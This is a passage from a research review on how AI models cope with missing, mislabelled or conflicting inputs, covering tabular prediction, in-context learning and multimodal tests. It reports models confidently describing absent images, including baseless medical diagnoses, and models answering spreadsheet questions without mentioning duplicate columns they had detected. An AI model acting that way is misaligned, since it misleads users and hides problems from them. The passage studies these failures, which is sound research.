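### Answers about pictures that aren't there

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models questions about an image without supplying one. The questions covered 20 categories, from medicine to general scenes. On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. With the kind of extra instructions often used in evaluations, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

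Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from several kinds of medical image without supplying the images, repeating the request 200 times for each kind. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but more of the answers overall were diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma. If an image failed to upload, the model could therefore give an urgent diagnosis with no basis.

They also ran four models on six standard tests of visual understanding with the images removed. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average because the wording of the questions gives away many answers, so this result should not be read as robustness to missing images. A small text-only model, trained on a chest X-ray test without its images, even outscored radiologists on new questions from that test.

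Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to training. Most training questions come with the right picture, so nothing teaches the model what to do without one. They suggest that it fills the gap with the pictures that usually accompany such a question:

```
p(answer | question, no image) = sum over images v of
                                 p(answer | question, v) × p(v | question)
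```

This would explain the diseases, because people are more likely to photograph a suspicious mole than healthy skin. The formula assumes the model averages in this way, which the training results don't prove. Ahmed and colleagues do prove that ignoring images raises the training loss only slightly if the questions already predict the answers. The increase equals the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known.

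Models are also poor at judging how much a missing input would change their answers. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten models one of two inputs, asked what they would answer with both, and then supplied the other. In a film genre task where the inputs were a plot summary and a poster, the median share of answers that changed was 70.1%. The median share that models expected to change was at most 9.6% in each of four tasks.

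A changed answer isn't necessarily a better one, and in the film task adding a single genre counts as a change. The prompt also included a hint that repeating an answer was normal if the other input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed this hint for two models, the expected share in the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, still well below the actual share.

### When filling a gap helps

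A language model can work out a missing value only from the remaining inputs and general knowledge. If another input contains the value, as with Filo's coat, filling the gap restores real evidence. Otherwise, the model can still make an informed guess, such as that a three-month-old cat is probably small. A classifier that has never learned this may benefit from having that guess in its input.

A language model's general knowledge is likely to help most with familiar data. *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) found that language models filled gaps well in tables from public datasets, and attributed this to what the models had learned in training. They may not do as well on private data, such as a clinic's records.

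Some facts are specific to one case, such as whether a particular cat has been vaccinated. If 70% of similar cats have been, a model that always writes "vaccinated" will be wrong for 30% of them, and the classifier can't distinguish the model's guesses from recorded facts.

Statisticians can handle missing values with multiple imputation. They fill each gap several times and treat disagreement among the results as a measure of uncertainty. If they fill a gap with "vaccinated" seven times out of ten and "not vaccinated" three times, the split shows how uncertain the value is.

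van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, applied the idea to questions about short passages. GPT-4o mini answered each question ten times as the passage was cut back in stages. In 148 cases where the model needed the passage, accuracy fell to 0.05 without it, but the commonest answer still made up 52% of the responses. The low accuracy is partly a result of how these cases were chosen. Still, the share of the commonest answer gave a poor warning, and entropy, which measures how widely the answers scatter, followed the loss of accuracy much more closely.

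Repeating a question doesn't expose every made-up answer, though. In about 10% of the full sample of 400 questions, the model gave the same wrong answer each time it lacked the passage, so entropy couldn't be used to detect the error. For example, when a question about American football asked what "AFC" stands for, the model answered with the Asian Football Confederation.

A simpler option is to not fill in missing values. *JoLT* (2025), a method for predicting table values with a language model, omits them from the prompt, and this worked as well as filling them in or better. Each remaining value follows its column name, which apparently makes it clear to the model which values are missing. The shelter could likewise drop the vaccination field or write "unknown".

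Developers can also train models to decline to answer when an image is missing or wrong. Ahmed and colleagues paired each training question with its real image, a blank one and two wrong ones, and made refusal the correct response to the blank and wrong images. Before this training, the models answered as if they had valid evidence in 45% to 88% of the tests with blank or wrong images. Afterwards, they did so in 3% to 18%, and never for blank images. However, they also refused some questions about real images, and the share they refused ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of one model.

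Tsai and colleagues' adversarial training also uses damaged inputs, but it rewards the classifier for still giving the original answer. That makes sense for Filo, because the photograph still shows the information missing from the table. When nothing in the remaining inputs supports an answer, the same training rewards a confident guess. PetFinder requires one of five classes for every test item, so a system gets no credit for saying that it doesn't know.

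## What happens when the description is wrong?

A false description is harder to notice than a blank field because nothing is visibly missing. If the shelter swaps two column names, every value still has a heading, and a model has no obvious reason to stop.

The model might ignore the false headings, follow them, or notice the conflict and either correct them or ask the user.

Accuracy alone can't distinguish these outcomes, because a model that ignores the headings can score the same as one that silently corrects them. Accuracy fell when Zeng and colleagues swapped the touch statistics of different clips. This shows that the false text had some effect, but not whether the model detected a problem.

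Some early evidence suggested that models ignore false descriptions. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2022), Webson and Pavlick tried more than 30 prompts for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some were irrelevant or misleading, such as one that asked whether the text was sports news. Models learned the task about as fast with many of these as with accurate instructions. But in most of the tests, the models also trained on labelled examples, which could have taught them the task regardless of the instruction. When the input is of a new kind, the description may be the only source of some facts about it.

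### Replacing column names with numbers

Column names are the best-studied descriptions of an input because researchers can change them without changing the data. The simplest test replaces them with meaningless labels.

Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024), in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on tables from the web to predict one column from the others. The resulting model, TabuLa-8B, reads each row as a list of "column is value" statements and can learn a new table from examples in the prompt. They replaced the informative column headings in a benchmark with X1, X2 and so on, and renamed the column to be predicted Y.

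For tables small enough for 16 demonstrations to fit in the prompt, the real names raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. With 32 demonstrations, they made almost no difference. Gardner and colleagues suggest that as demonstrations accumulate, the model relies more on the values and less on the names.

That explanation is plausible, but the set of tables changed too. Each comparison included only tables whose demonstrations fit in the prompt, so the tables in the 32-demonstration test must have had shorter rows. Column names may matter less in such tables, regardless of the number of demonstrations. The values also kept their meaning, so a column called X1 could easily be identified from values such as "cat" and "dog".

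The meaning of the values mattered more than the column names in a test of a different kind of model. *ConTextTab* (Spinaci, Polewczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a network built specifically for tables that, like TabuLa-8B, learns from demonstrations in its input. A text encoder turns each column name into an embedding, and the network adds this to the embedding of every cell in the column.

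Replacing the column names with "col1", "col2" and so on lowered average accuracy by about 1 point. On tasks that predict a number, it lowered R² (the share of the variation that the predictions explain) by about 2 points. Replacing the text in the cells with arbitrary codes lowered accuracy by 2.7 points and R² by 4.8 points. This benchmark, CARTE, contains text-rich tables, so the effects may be smaller on other benchmarks.

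The loss from removing names was small but consistent, and the model with real names did better in 92% of the comparisons. Names helped even though ConTextTab can use thousands of labelled rows at once, far more than TabuLa-8B, so examples don't always make names redundant. But ConTextTab was trained on tables with real names, and a model trained without them might have lost less.

Spinaci and colleagues also tried to improve the names. They gave a language model the column names and five rows of each table, had it write a description of every column, and added each description to the column's name. This brought no significant gain, probably because the descriptions gave the network little information that wasn't already in the table.

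### Memory of the dataset

A language model may also recognise a public table from its training data and recall the answers. Changing the column names could then lower its score by making the table harder to recognise, even if the names never helped it learn.

In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tried to separate memory from learning. They first checked which datasets GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised, for example by showing them some rows of a file and asking for the next one. Both models could reproduce at least the opening rows of several popular datasets, and GPT-4 could reproduce some datasets in full. They found no sign of memorisation for datasets that were recent or required registration to download.

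They then gave the models 20 demonstrations from each dataset in four versions. The first left the data unchanged and named the dataset in the prompt. The second altered a few unimportant digits and any identifying details, such as passengers' names. The third dropped the dataset's name and reworded column names and codes without changing their meaning, so "BMI" became "Body mass index". The fourth called the columns X1, X2 and so on, replaced text with codes, and rescaled the numbers so that each column averaged zero.

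These are averages of GPT-4's accuracy, calculated from the scores for each dataset:

| Version | Five memorised datasets | Four new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.2% | 69.0% |
| Digits and identifiers altered | 85.2% | 69.5% |
| Names and codes reworded | 82.8% | 70.3% |
| Names removed, values recoded | 74.4% | 54.8% |

On the memorised datasets, GPT-4's accuracy fell even when the changes kept the meaning. The largest drop was on the Titanic passenger list, where altering digits and identifiers lowered accuracy from 96% to 82%. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 79% on the same task, so GPT-4 had probably recalled many of the passengers.

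The new datasets are better evidence about learning. Rewording made almost no difference to the score, and removing the meaning lowered it by about 15 points. We would expect this from a model that uses content rather than surface form. The table leaves out a fifth new dataset, about passengers on an imaginary spaceship, where removing the meaning caused no such drop. Its column names are fictional, so GPT-4 had little knowledge that could connect them to the answer.

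The last version changed both the names and the scale of the values. An age of 30 might become −0.4, which hides the fact that the column contains ages. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the models depend on familiar names and on the natural scale of the values, but their experiment can't show how much of the 15 points is due to each.

On invented numbers, where general knowledge is useless, GPT-4 did about as well as logistic regression when given two columns and 20 demonstrations. It fell behind as the number of columns grew. With eight columns, it kept improving up to 200 demonstrations but never caught up. GPT-4 could therefore learn from unnamed numbers, though less efficiently than a simple statistical method.

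### Wrong names and neutral names

If a model does worse with wrong names than with true ones, it is tempting to conclude that the true names helped. But the wrong names may simply have misled it. Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, separate the two effects by adding a neutral condition:

```
content sensitivity = score with true names − score with wrong names
predictive utility  = score with true names − score with neutral names
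```

The difference between the two measures is the score with neutral names minus the score with wrong names, which is how much the false description lowers the score.

The neutral condition has to remove the meaning of the names and keep everything else the same, including the prompt format, the model and its training. Deleting the names also changes the format, because it turns "The age is 3" into "3". Sheem and colleagues instead replaced the names with labels such as "feature_001".

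They reran the experiment in which Hegselmann and colleagues had attached column names to the wrong values. The model, TabLLM, received no labelled examples from the nine test datasets. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the differences for four of the datasets and the average of all nine:

| Dataset | True minus wrong | True minus neutral | Neutral minus wrong |
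|---|---|---|---|
| Car | +0.409 | +0.300 | +0.108 |
| Jungle | +0.230 | +0.025 | +0.206 |
| Credit-g | +0.066 | −0.003 | +0.069 |
| Bank | −0.032 | +0.089 | −0.121 |
| All nine | +0.112 | +0.088 | +0.024 |

For Car, a task of judging cars from facts such as price and safety, the true names were very useful. For Jungle, which is about positions in a board game, the true names hardly helped, but the wrong names made the results much worse, apparently because the model followed them. A researcher who compared only true and wrong names would have concluded that the true names were valuable in both cases.

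Strangely, wrong names did better than true ones on Bank, and much better than neutral ones, possibly because the shuffled names still included all the original words. The model could have inferred from them that the table was about banking, even though each name was attached to the wrong value.

The measured benefit of the true names also depended on which neutral label each column got. Sheem and colleagues tried 24 ways of assigning the same numbered labels to the columns, keeping the column order and all the values unchanged. On Heart, another of the nine datasets, the benefit ranged from −0.021 to +0.143. The gap between the lowest and highest result averaged 0.11 across the nine datasets. Chance in the choice of test items explained at most about a fifth of the variation.

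This is almost purely sensitivity to form, since "feature_001" contains no more information about a patient's heart than "feature_002" does. It also means that the benefit of a description can't be measured exactly against any single neutral condition. The average benefit over the nine datasets was positive with all 24 assignments, ranging from 0.088 to 0.124.

Labelled examples reduced the benefit, as they had for TabuLa-8B. After fine-tuning on 512 examples from each dataset, the advantage of true names over neutral ones fell from 0.088 to 0.007. Fine-tuning changed the model's weights, so this result concerns training rather than in-context learning, but the reason is probably the same. With enough examples, a model can learn how each column relates to the answer without relying on the column's name.

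False facts can make a method perform worse even when true facts don't help it. In tests on health surveys from the United States and Korea, Sheem and colleagues gave a conventional decision-tree method facts such as "blood pressure rises with age". The true facts changed the score by −0.002 compared with giving none, because the method could already find those relations in the data. Reversing the facts, so that blood pressure supposedly fell with age, made the score 0.183 worse than with the true ones.

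A description helped much more when the data didn't reveal the same information. The two surveys code some answers in opposite directions, so the same number can point to "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Without the codebook, a method trained mainly on one survey did worse than guessing on diabetes and smoking in the other. Across ten yes-or-no health questions, the correct codes raised AUROC by an average of 0.197.

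Sheem and colleagues also checked 25 published comparisons from nine studies. Eighteen came with an explicit claim that a description improved prediction, but only one of these had a control that clearly isolated the benefit. Eleven of the other controls broke at least one of the rules, and six were described too vaguely to judge. By the same rules, the X1 and X2 test of TabuLa-8B is a reasonable measure of benefit, but the last version in *Elephants Never Forget* isn't, because it also altered the values.

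### Is the table's layout to blame?

Layout might explain language models' poor results on tables, since even the numbering of columns can change a score. A comma-separated file presents a table row by row, so the values of one column are far apart in the text, and the model may be unable to put the column back together.

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested this explanation in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* and rejected it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the training and test rows of small datasets as comma-separated text, with no tools. In one experiment, they added the right answers as an extra column among as many as 60 others. The model only had to find that column and copy it. It did so almost perfectly at most table widths, and its accuracy showed no clear decline as the tables got wider.

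They also ruled out long decimals, overlapping classes and the number of predictions requested at once. The problem was the number of columns. To vary that number, they replaced the original columns with random mixtures of them, so a dataset with 30 columns could become one with 2, 4, 8 or 16. With more columns, eight conventional methods did as well or better, but the language model did worse. With 16 or more, it did no better on most datasets than always choosing the most common class.

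The researchers then spread invented datasets with only two underlying dimensions over up to 64 columns. The language model's accuracy fell quickly, while the conventional methods held steady or improved. This agrees with GPT-4's difficulty with wide tables of unnamed numbers.

The copying test shows that the model could read a single column in this format. Garnelo and Czarnecki didn't compare the same task in JSON or sentences, so the format might still matter when the model has to combine 30 columns. Their main test also couldn't show any benefit from names. A random mixture of age, weight and adoption fee has no ordinary name, so the model had to work without the general knowledge that helps it most.

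Other tests of layout also found modest effects. Gardner and colleagues shuffled the columns of 32 datasets and saw a small drop in TabuLa-8B's accuracy, within the margin of error. They suggest that the original order may help the model because people often put related columns side by side.

*TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models that could analyse files by writing and running code. The study changed tables in ways that preserved the right answer and counted how often a model failed a task it had solved before the change. The average failure rate ranged from 9.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 37.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model. Shuffling rows, shuffling columns and replacing a heading with a synonym caused relatively few failures. Splitting data across several sheets caused more, as did adding rows marked as samples or summaries, which the model had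 to leave out.

These rates may be somewhat too high. They count only tasks that a model got right the first time, so a random mistake on the second attempt counts as a failure, while a lucky success after an earlier mistake isn't counted. Code also protects a model from some layout changes, since a program that looks up a column by name works wherever the column is.

### Two columns with the same name

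The other half of *TrustDABench* tested whether models would report the problem when a question was impossible to answer. In some cases it removed a column or a file, and in others it created a conflict, such as two columns with the same heading.

In a spreadsheet of performance scores for 619 outsourced staff, the researchers renamed the column "Dimension Score 1" to "Total Score", a name another column already had. They then asked for the average score and the share of high performers. GPT-5.5 spotted the duplicate name and found that the two columns differed in 399 rows. It then chose the one "explicitly named" Total Score. Both columns had that name in the file, but the software GPT-5.5 used to read it had added ".1" to the second heading.

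GPT-5.5 reported an average of 3.93, with 58.48% high performers, and gave no warning. Using the other column, the average is 3.96 and the share of high performers is 69.79%. The averages are so close that a user who checked only those would probably miss the error.

In a similar case, a staff file had two columns called "Your Age", one of which contained years since joining. Qwen3.7-Max picked the first, cleaned the data carefully and reported the number of people in each age group. Shi and colleagues count this as a failure, because the headings gave no reason to prefer either column. That may be slightly harsh, since people are always older than their years of service, so comparing the columns row by row might have shown which column held ages. The model's recorded steps don't include such a comparison.

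A language model scored the answers, giving 1 point for refusing or asking for clarification with a valid reason, half a point for mentioning the problem but answering anyway, and nothing for answering without mentioning the problem. GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, 24.2%. The average across all eight models was 16.49% when information was missing and 0.46% when it conflicted.

Models are poor at reporting missing data and almost never report a conflict. A missing column can make a program fail with an error, which is hard to overlook, but with two columns of the same name, the program still runs and produces a plausible number. In another case, a ledger gave two different quantities, 43 and 25, for what was apparently the same batch of range hoods. Claude Sonnet 5 added both and reported a total of 1,176, when the correct total was either 1,151 or 1,133.

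The scores depend on what a model tells the user, so they don't show how often it notices a conflict. GPT-5.5 noticed the duplicate heading but got no credit because its answer didn't mention it. Still, about three-quarters of the failures on one of the two datasets had no recorded sign that the model had seen a problem. That share includes failures involving missing information as well as conflicts.

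### When the picture contradicts the sound

A description can also accompany the input it describes. In *Multi-modal user interface control detection using cross-attention*, Moradi, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find buttons, checkboxes and other controls in screenshots, using both the image and a description of it written by a GPT model. On a collection of more than 16,000 screenshots, the descriptions improved detection, especially of items that are hard to recognise by sight, such as checked boxes and graph axes.

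The simplest version of the network adds the text features to the image features. Another version learns a weight for each source but uses the same weights for every screenshot, whether or not the image supports the description. An average gain from mostly accurate text is therefore weak evidence of how either version handles a screenshot whose description mentions a button that isn't there.

Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, deliberately created conflicts like this using pictures and sounds. They tested models that accept both, asking only about the sound. In ordinary videos, a model can often answer such questions from the picture, because a cello that is visible can usually be heard too.

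They took two clips with different answers to the same question and made all four combinations of picture and sound. For each one, they measured the margin, which is the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. Suppose the question is "Is there a cello sound?" and a model gives these margins for "yes" over "no":

| Picture | Sound | Right answer | Margin for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
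| Cello | Cello | yes | 3 |
| Cello | Trumpet | no | 1 |
| Trumpet | Cello | yes | −1 |
| Trumpet | Trumpet | no | −3 |

A positive margin means that the model prefers "yes". It answers correctly for both original clips, so a normal test would give it full marks. For the two mixed clips, it follows the picture and gets both wrong. The size of each influence is the average change in the margin when only that input changes:

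```
effect of sound   = ((3 − 1) + (−1 + 3)) / 2 = 2
effect of picture = ((3 + 1) + (1 + 3)) / 2  = 4
Shortcut Index    = 4 / (2 + 4) = 0.67
```

The Shortcut Index is the picture's share of the total effect. It should be 0 for a question about sound and 1 for a question about the picture.

On questions about sound, the index was 0.50 for HumanOmniV2, a model built on Qwen2.5-Omni, and 0.55 for a related model that Ma and Lin later repaired. The picture influenced both models' answers about as much as the sound did. MiniCPM-o 2.6, a model from another family, had the same problem. When the model with the 0.55 index wrote out its reasoning and answer, it followed the sound in only 43% of the mixed clips. The other 57% includes unreadable answers as well as answers that followed the picture.

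Further training with rewards didn't remove the shortcut of answering from the picture. Rewarding correct answers can't remove it on ordinary clips, because the shortcut usually gives the correct answer. Ma and Lin also tried rewards based on another model's judgment of how well the system described its inputs, and these increased the picture's influence.

Their repair trains the model on the mixed clips and labels each one according to the input the question asks about. For a question about sound, the labels are the "right answer" column above. Each picture then appears once with "yes" and once with "no", so the picture doesn't predict the answer. Whether the picture and sound match doesn't predict it either, since each answer has one matching clip and one mixed clip, which leaves only the sound. For questions about the picture, the labels follow the picture, so the model has to use the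 question to decide which input matters.

On questions held back until the end, the index fell from 0.559 to 0.224, a reduction of 59.9%, and the share of mixed clips on which the model followed the sound rose by 13.7 percentage points. On development-set questions about the picture, the index rose from 0.71 to 0.87, so the model hadn't just learned to prefer sound. The repair also worked on an unfamiliar collection of everyday sounds, where the picture's effect fell by 62%.

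Even a perfect model would probably not reach an index of exactly zero. The formula ignores the sign of each effect, so small random effects in opposite directions add to the index instead of cancelling. In the development set, the picture's average effect fell almost to zero while the index was still about 0.19.

Ma and Lin compared this with training the model to report that the picture and sound didn't match, which left the index about twice as high as the full repair did. Learning to notice a conflict apparently didn't teach the model which input to trust. The full repair has the opposite limitation, because it rewards the model for answering from the right input but never for mentioning that the other input conflicts with it.

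Relabelling works because the question determines which input the model should rely on. When a question depended on both picture and sound, the mixed clips had no correct label, so Ma and Lin left them out of the training. Similarly, when a spreadsheet has two columns called "Total Score", nothing in the question indicates which one is meant, so the model can't be trained to pick the right one and has to ask.

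## Do models learn from the examples or copy their form?

Demonstrations can clarify an ambiguous description. If a spreadsheet has two columns called "Total Score", a few rows paired with their correct totals can show which column to use. But to learn this, the model has to compare each answer with its row. It might instead copy the usual answer format, give the most common answer, or repeat the answer from the demonstration most similar to the query. These shortcuts often produce the right answer, so a good score is weak evidence that the model learned the task from the demonstrations.

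### Random answers in the demonstrations

The debate goes back to 2022, when *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* tested what happens when the demonstrations in a prompt have random answers. The study tested six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, on 26 datasets covering familiar tasks such as judging sentiment and spotting paraphrases. It used two ways of scoring the answers. With 16 demonstrations, random answers lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with averages of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

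Demonstrations with answers that were always wrong also did little harm. In three of four tests, the models kept 92% to 100% of the improvement from correct demonstrations. In the fourth, performance fell by nearly 10%.

Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most setups, and replacing the answers with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the answer itself. Apparently, the models could already do the task and used the demonstrations to identify the kind of text they would be given and which answers were allowed.

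The result may not hold for new kinds of input, and it also seems to depend on model size. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 finding that large models can learn from demonstrations whose labels have no natural connection to the task, while small ones rely on the labels' usual meanings.

In a recent test on pictures, shuffled answers hurt a large model much more than a small one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, gave Qwen3-VL models 32 demonstrations with shuffled answers. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 57.5%, compared with 81.1% when it had no demonstrations. The smallest, with 2 billion, hardly changed (63.7% to 63.4%). False pairings can mislead a model only if it uses the link between picture and answer, so the large model was evidently doing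 so.

Demonstrations can also help by bringing out text a model has memorised. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 received the first part of an item from a public dataset and had to write the rest. Without demonstrations, it reproduced 11% to 16.5% of the items exactly or almost exactly, depending on the dataset. With 25 or 50 demonstrations, the range was 18% to 63.5%, and with 100 or 200 it was 24% to 75%.

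Most of this effect came from the demonstrations' text, and their labels added little. That would be another reason random labels are often harmless. Golchin and colleagues found that when demonstrations improved accuracy on the actual tasks, accuracy correlated strongly with memorisation. However, they deliberately chose datasets that GPT-4 had trained on, and a correlation can't show how much of the improvement came from memory.

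### Breaking a code

Whether this counts as learning depends partly on the definition. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, notes that in-context learning doesn't explicitly encode what a model observes. Instead, the model combines its prior knowledge with the examples in the prompt. De Wynter argues that this still fits the mathematical definition of learning, but that only experiments can show how it works in practice.

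In one such experiment, reported in *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) made a familiar task unfamiliar by replacing some of the words in the demonstrations and the query with unrelated words. In the reversible version, a given word always gets the same replacement. In the irreversible version, it gets a new random replacement each time it occurs.

Suppose the reversible code turns "kitten" into "river", "gentle" into "yellow" and "loves" into "Tuesday":

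```
Original:      The kitten is gentle, and the kitten loves children.
Reversible:    The river is yellow, and the river Tuesday children.
Irreversible:  The yellow is river, and the Tuesday yellow children.
```

Both coded sentences look like nonsense, and neither is likely to have appeared in a model's training data. But with enough demonstrations, a model could work out the reversible code, or at least notice that "yellow" tends to come with the answer "positive". The irreversible code leaves nothing to work out. The difference in accuracy is therefore a measure of learning:

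```
learning gap = accuracy with reversible code − accuracy with irreversible code
```

Fang and colleagues coded the same words in both versions and exchanged each one only with words that were about as common, because models handle rare words less well. They left punctuation unchanged and, where possible, chose demonstrations containing the query's coded words, so that the model had a chance to learn them.

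These are the accuracies with 20 demonstrations, first with the irreversible code and then with the reversible one:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| Sentence endings (HellaSwag) | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
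| Pronouns (WinoGrande) | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

The gap averaged 3.3 points over the 16 comparisons. It was positive for every model on both kinds of review and close to zero on pronouns. It widened with more demonstrations on product reviews, where Llama's gap grew from 4.7 points with 5 demonstrations to 10.1 with 50. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored higher on both codes, but its gap was no larger.

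The gap probably understates learning, because models can also learn from the uncoded words, which raises both scores equally. But a model could produce the gap without working out the code. To classify a review, it can link "yellow" directly to "positive" without ever recovering the word "gentle". In the pronoun task, a single word rarely indicates the answer, which may be why the gap disappears there. Another possible reason is that the code for that task covered only a tenth of the vocabulary, compared with half or more for the reviews, so there was less to learn.

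Niu and colleagues tested the Pythia models, a family of open models in many sizes, on meaningless sequences of random word fragments, such as "Category 40 ids node". After some unrelated fragments, the first three fragments appeared again, and the model had to continue with "node". The models could do this, although they can hardly have memorised random sequences. They did worse when the fragments were rare.

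A program that copies patterns by a general rule would do equally well with rare and common fragments. So the models were neither reproducing their training data nor applying a rule that works for any symbols. This is a problem for new kinds of input, since the codes and strings people use for molecules or sensor readings may well break into unusual fragments.

### A language from a grammar book

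An unfamiliar language is a more natural test than a code, and it lets researchers compare examples with explanations. Kalamang is a newly documented language that was essentially absent from models' training data. An earlier study, *Machine Translation from One Book*, suggested that a model could translate it when given a 500-page grammar in the prompt. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested parts of the book separately to see which ones helped.

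They separated its bilingual examples, which are sentences, phrases and words with their translations, from the explanations of grammar. The explanations make up about four-fifths of the text. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts very long prompts, then translated 100 test sentences with different parts of the book. The scores are chrF++, which measures how many short runs of letters and words a translation shares with the reference:

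| In the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| No material | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Bilingual examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

A gloss labels each part of a word with its meaning or grammatical role.

According to the paper's summary, the book's explanations add 0.7 points for translation into Kalamang and subtract 0.3 for translation into English. The first figure compares the whole book with the glossed sentences, while the second compares it with the bilingual examples. With the bilingual examples as the baseline for both, the explanations add 3.6 points into Kalamang and still subtract 0.3 into English. The case against the explanations is therefore a little weaker than the summary suggests, though the benefit is small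 for 80,000 words of text.

Removing the examples lowered scores far more. According to the summary, the loss was up to 8 points, roughly the difference between having only the examples and having only the explanations. Compared with using the whole book, the loss was 11.8 points when translating into Kalamang and 6.9 when translating into English.

The explanations alone doubled the score Gemini got with no material, but a word list a ninth as long did better. About 800 words of the book's example sentences scored 38.9 for translation into Kalamang, more than the entire book. Aycock and colleagues found a similar pattern in Nepali and Guarani, which models have seen a little of. In those languages, the examples alone beat the whole book by up to 4 points.

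The form of an explanation also seems to matter. In another test, Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from one with its words rearranged. It did up to 8% better with a list of the language's standard features, such as its word order, than with the whole book. The model could apparently use grammatical facts from a list for a task about grammar, but it couldn't use the linguist's prose to translate better.

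These results differ greatly from those of the experiments with random answers. What a model takes from an example seems to depend on what it already knows. It can judge the sentiment of a film review without any examples, so examples with wrong answers do little harm. But it can't guess the Kalamang word for "dog", so it needs the correct translation.

### Speech in endangered languages

Speech adds a second modality to the problem. Li and Niehues (2026), in *Multimodal In-context Learning for ASR of Low-resource Languages*, tested two models that accept sound, Phi-4 and Qwen3-Omni, on Khinalug, Kichwa and Mboshi. They picked endangered languages because the models were unlikely to have met them in training, although nobody outside the companies can be sure. (ASR stands for automatic speech recognition.)

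The models received up to 100 examples, either as text alone or as recordings with their transcripts. Li and Niehues measured perplexity, which shows how unexpected the correct transcript is to the model:

```
perplexity = exp( −average of log p(next piece of the correct transcript) )
```

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely pieces each time, so lower is better. These are the results for Qwen3-Omni on Mboshi:

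| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text examples, no recording of the query | 2,320 | 172 | 80 | 40 | 23 | 20 |
| Text examples, with recording of the query | 178 | 51 | 29 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Paired examples, with recording of the query | 189 | 34 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

Some of the early improvement probably came from copying the form of the examples. Li and Niehues had lowercased the transcripts and removed the punctuation, and a single example is enough to show that. But this doesn't easily explain why perplexity kept falling between 10 and 50 examples. By then the model must have been learning something about Mboshi, such as its spelling and common words.

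The query's recording helped at every point, which shows that the model used the sound. Including recordings in the examples improved results further in Mboshi, but much less in the other two languages, and the benefit disappeared with 100 examples. Phi-4 did worse with long prompts that included recordings than with text alone. With 50 Mboshi examples, adding the recordings raised its perplexity from 42 to 70. Phi-4 had trained on about a ninth as much audio as Qwen3-Omni, and Li and Niehues suggest that this explains the difference.

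To test whether the model uses the link between sounds and letters, one could pair each transcript with the wrong recording, much as the clips were swapped in the glove experiment.

Fine-tuning a model on prompts that contain examples seems to help even when the examples are in other languages. Li and Niehues fine-tuned Phi-4 on such prompts in 143 languages, which didn't include the three they tested. With 10 text examples, its perplexity on Kichwa fell from 39 to 10. Fine-tuning on Kichwa itself brought it to 7.

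Low perplexity is not the same as good transcription, because the model only has to rate a correct transcript that somebody else has supplied. When Li and Niehues asked the models to write the transcripts themselves, the results were poor. They got better ones by having a conventional speech recogniser propose 10 transcripts and choosing between them:

```
choice = the transcript with the highest (recogniser's score + language model's log-probability)
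```

Here the recogniser handles the sound, and the examples help the language model judge which transcript looks most like the language. Li and Niehues (2025), in *In-context Language Learning for Endangered Languages in Speech Recognition*, found that text alone also helped with this for four endangered languages.

When a model can already transcribe a language, examples can directly improve its transcripts. In *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation to Speakers and Language Varieties*, about 50 seconds of example speech cut Phi-4's word error rate in English by a relative 19.7%, or 1.2 percentage points. Phi-4 could already transcribe English, so it only had to adjust to an accent or a voice.

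### Demonstrations from a different dataset

If a model learns how to do a task from its demonstrations, demonstrations from a somewhat different dataset should still help. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, using two public datasets of questions about photographs. TextVQA has questions about writing in a picture, such as the name on a shop, and OK-VQA has questions that need general knowledge, such as what a rack on a bus is for.

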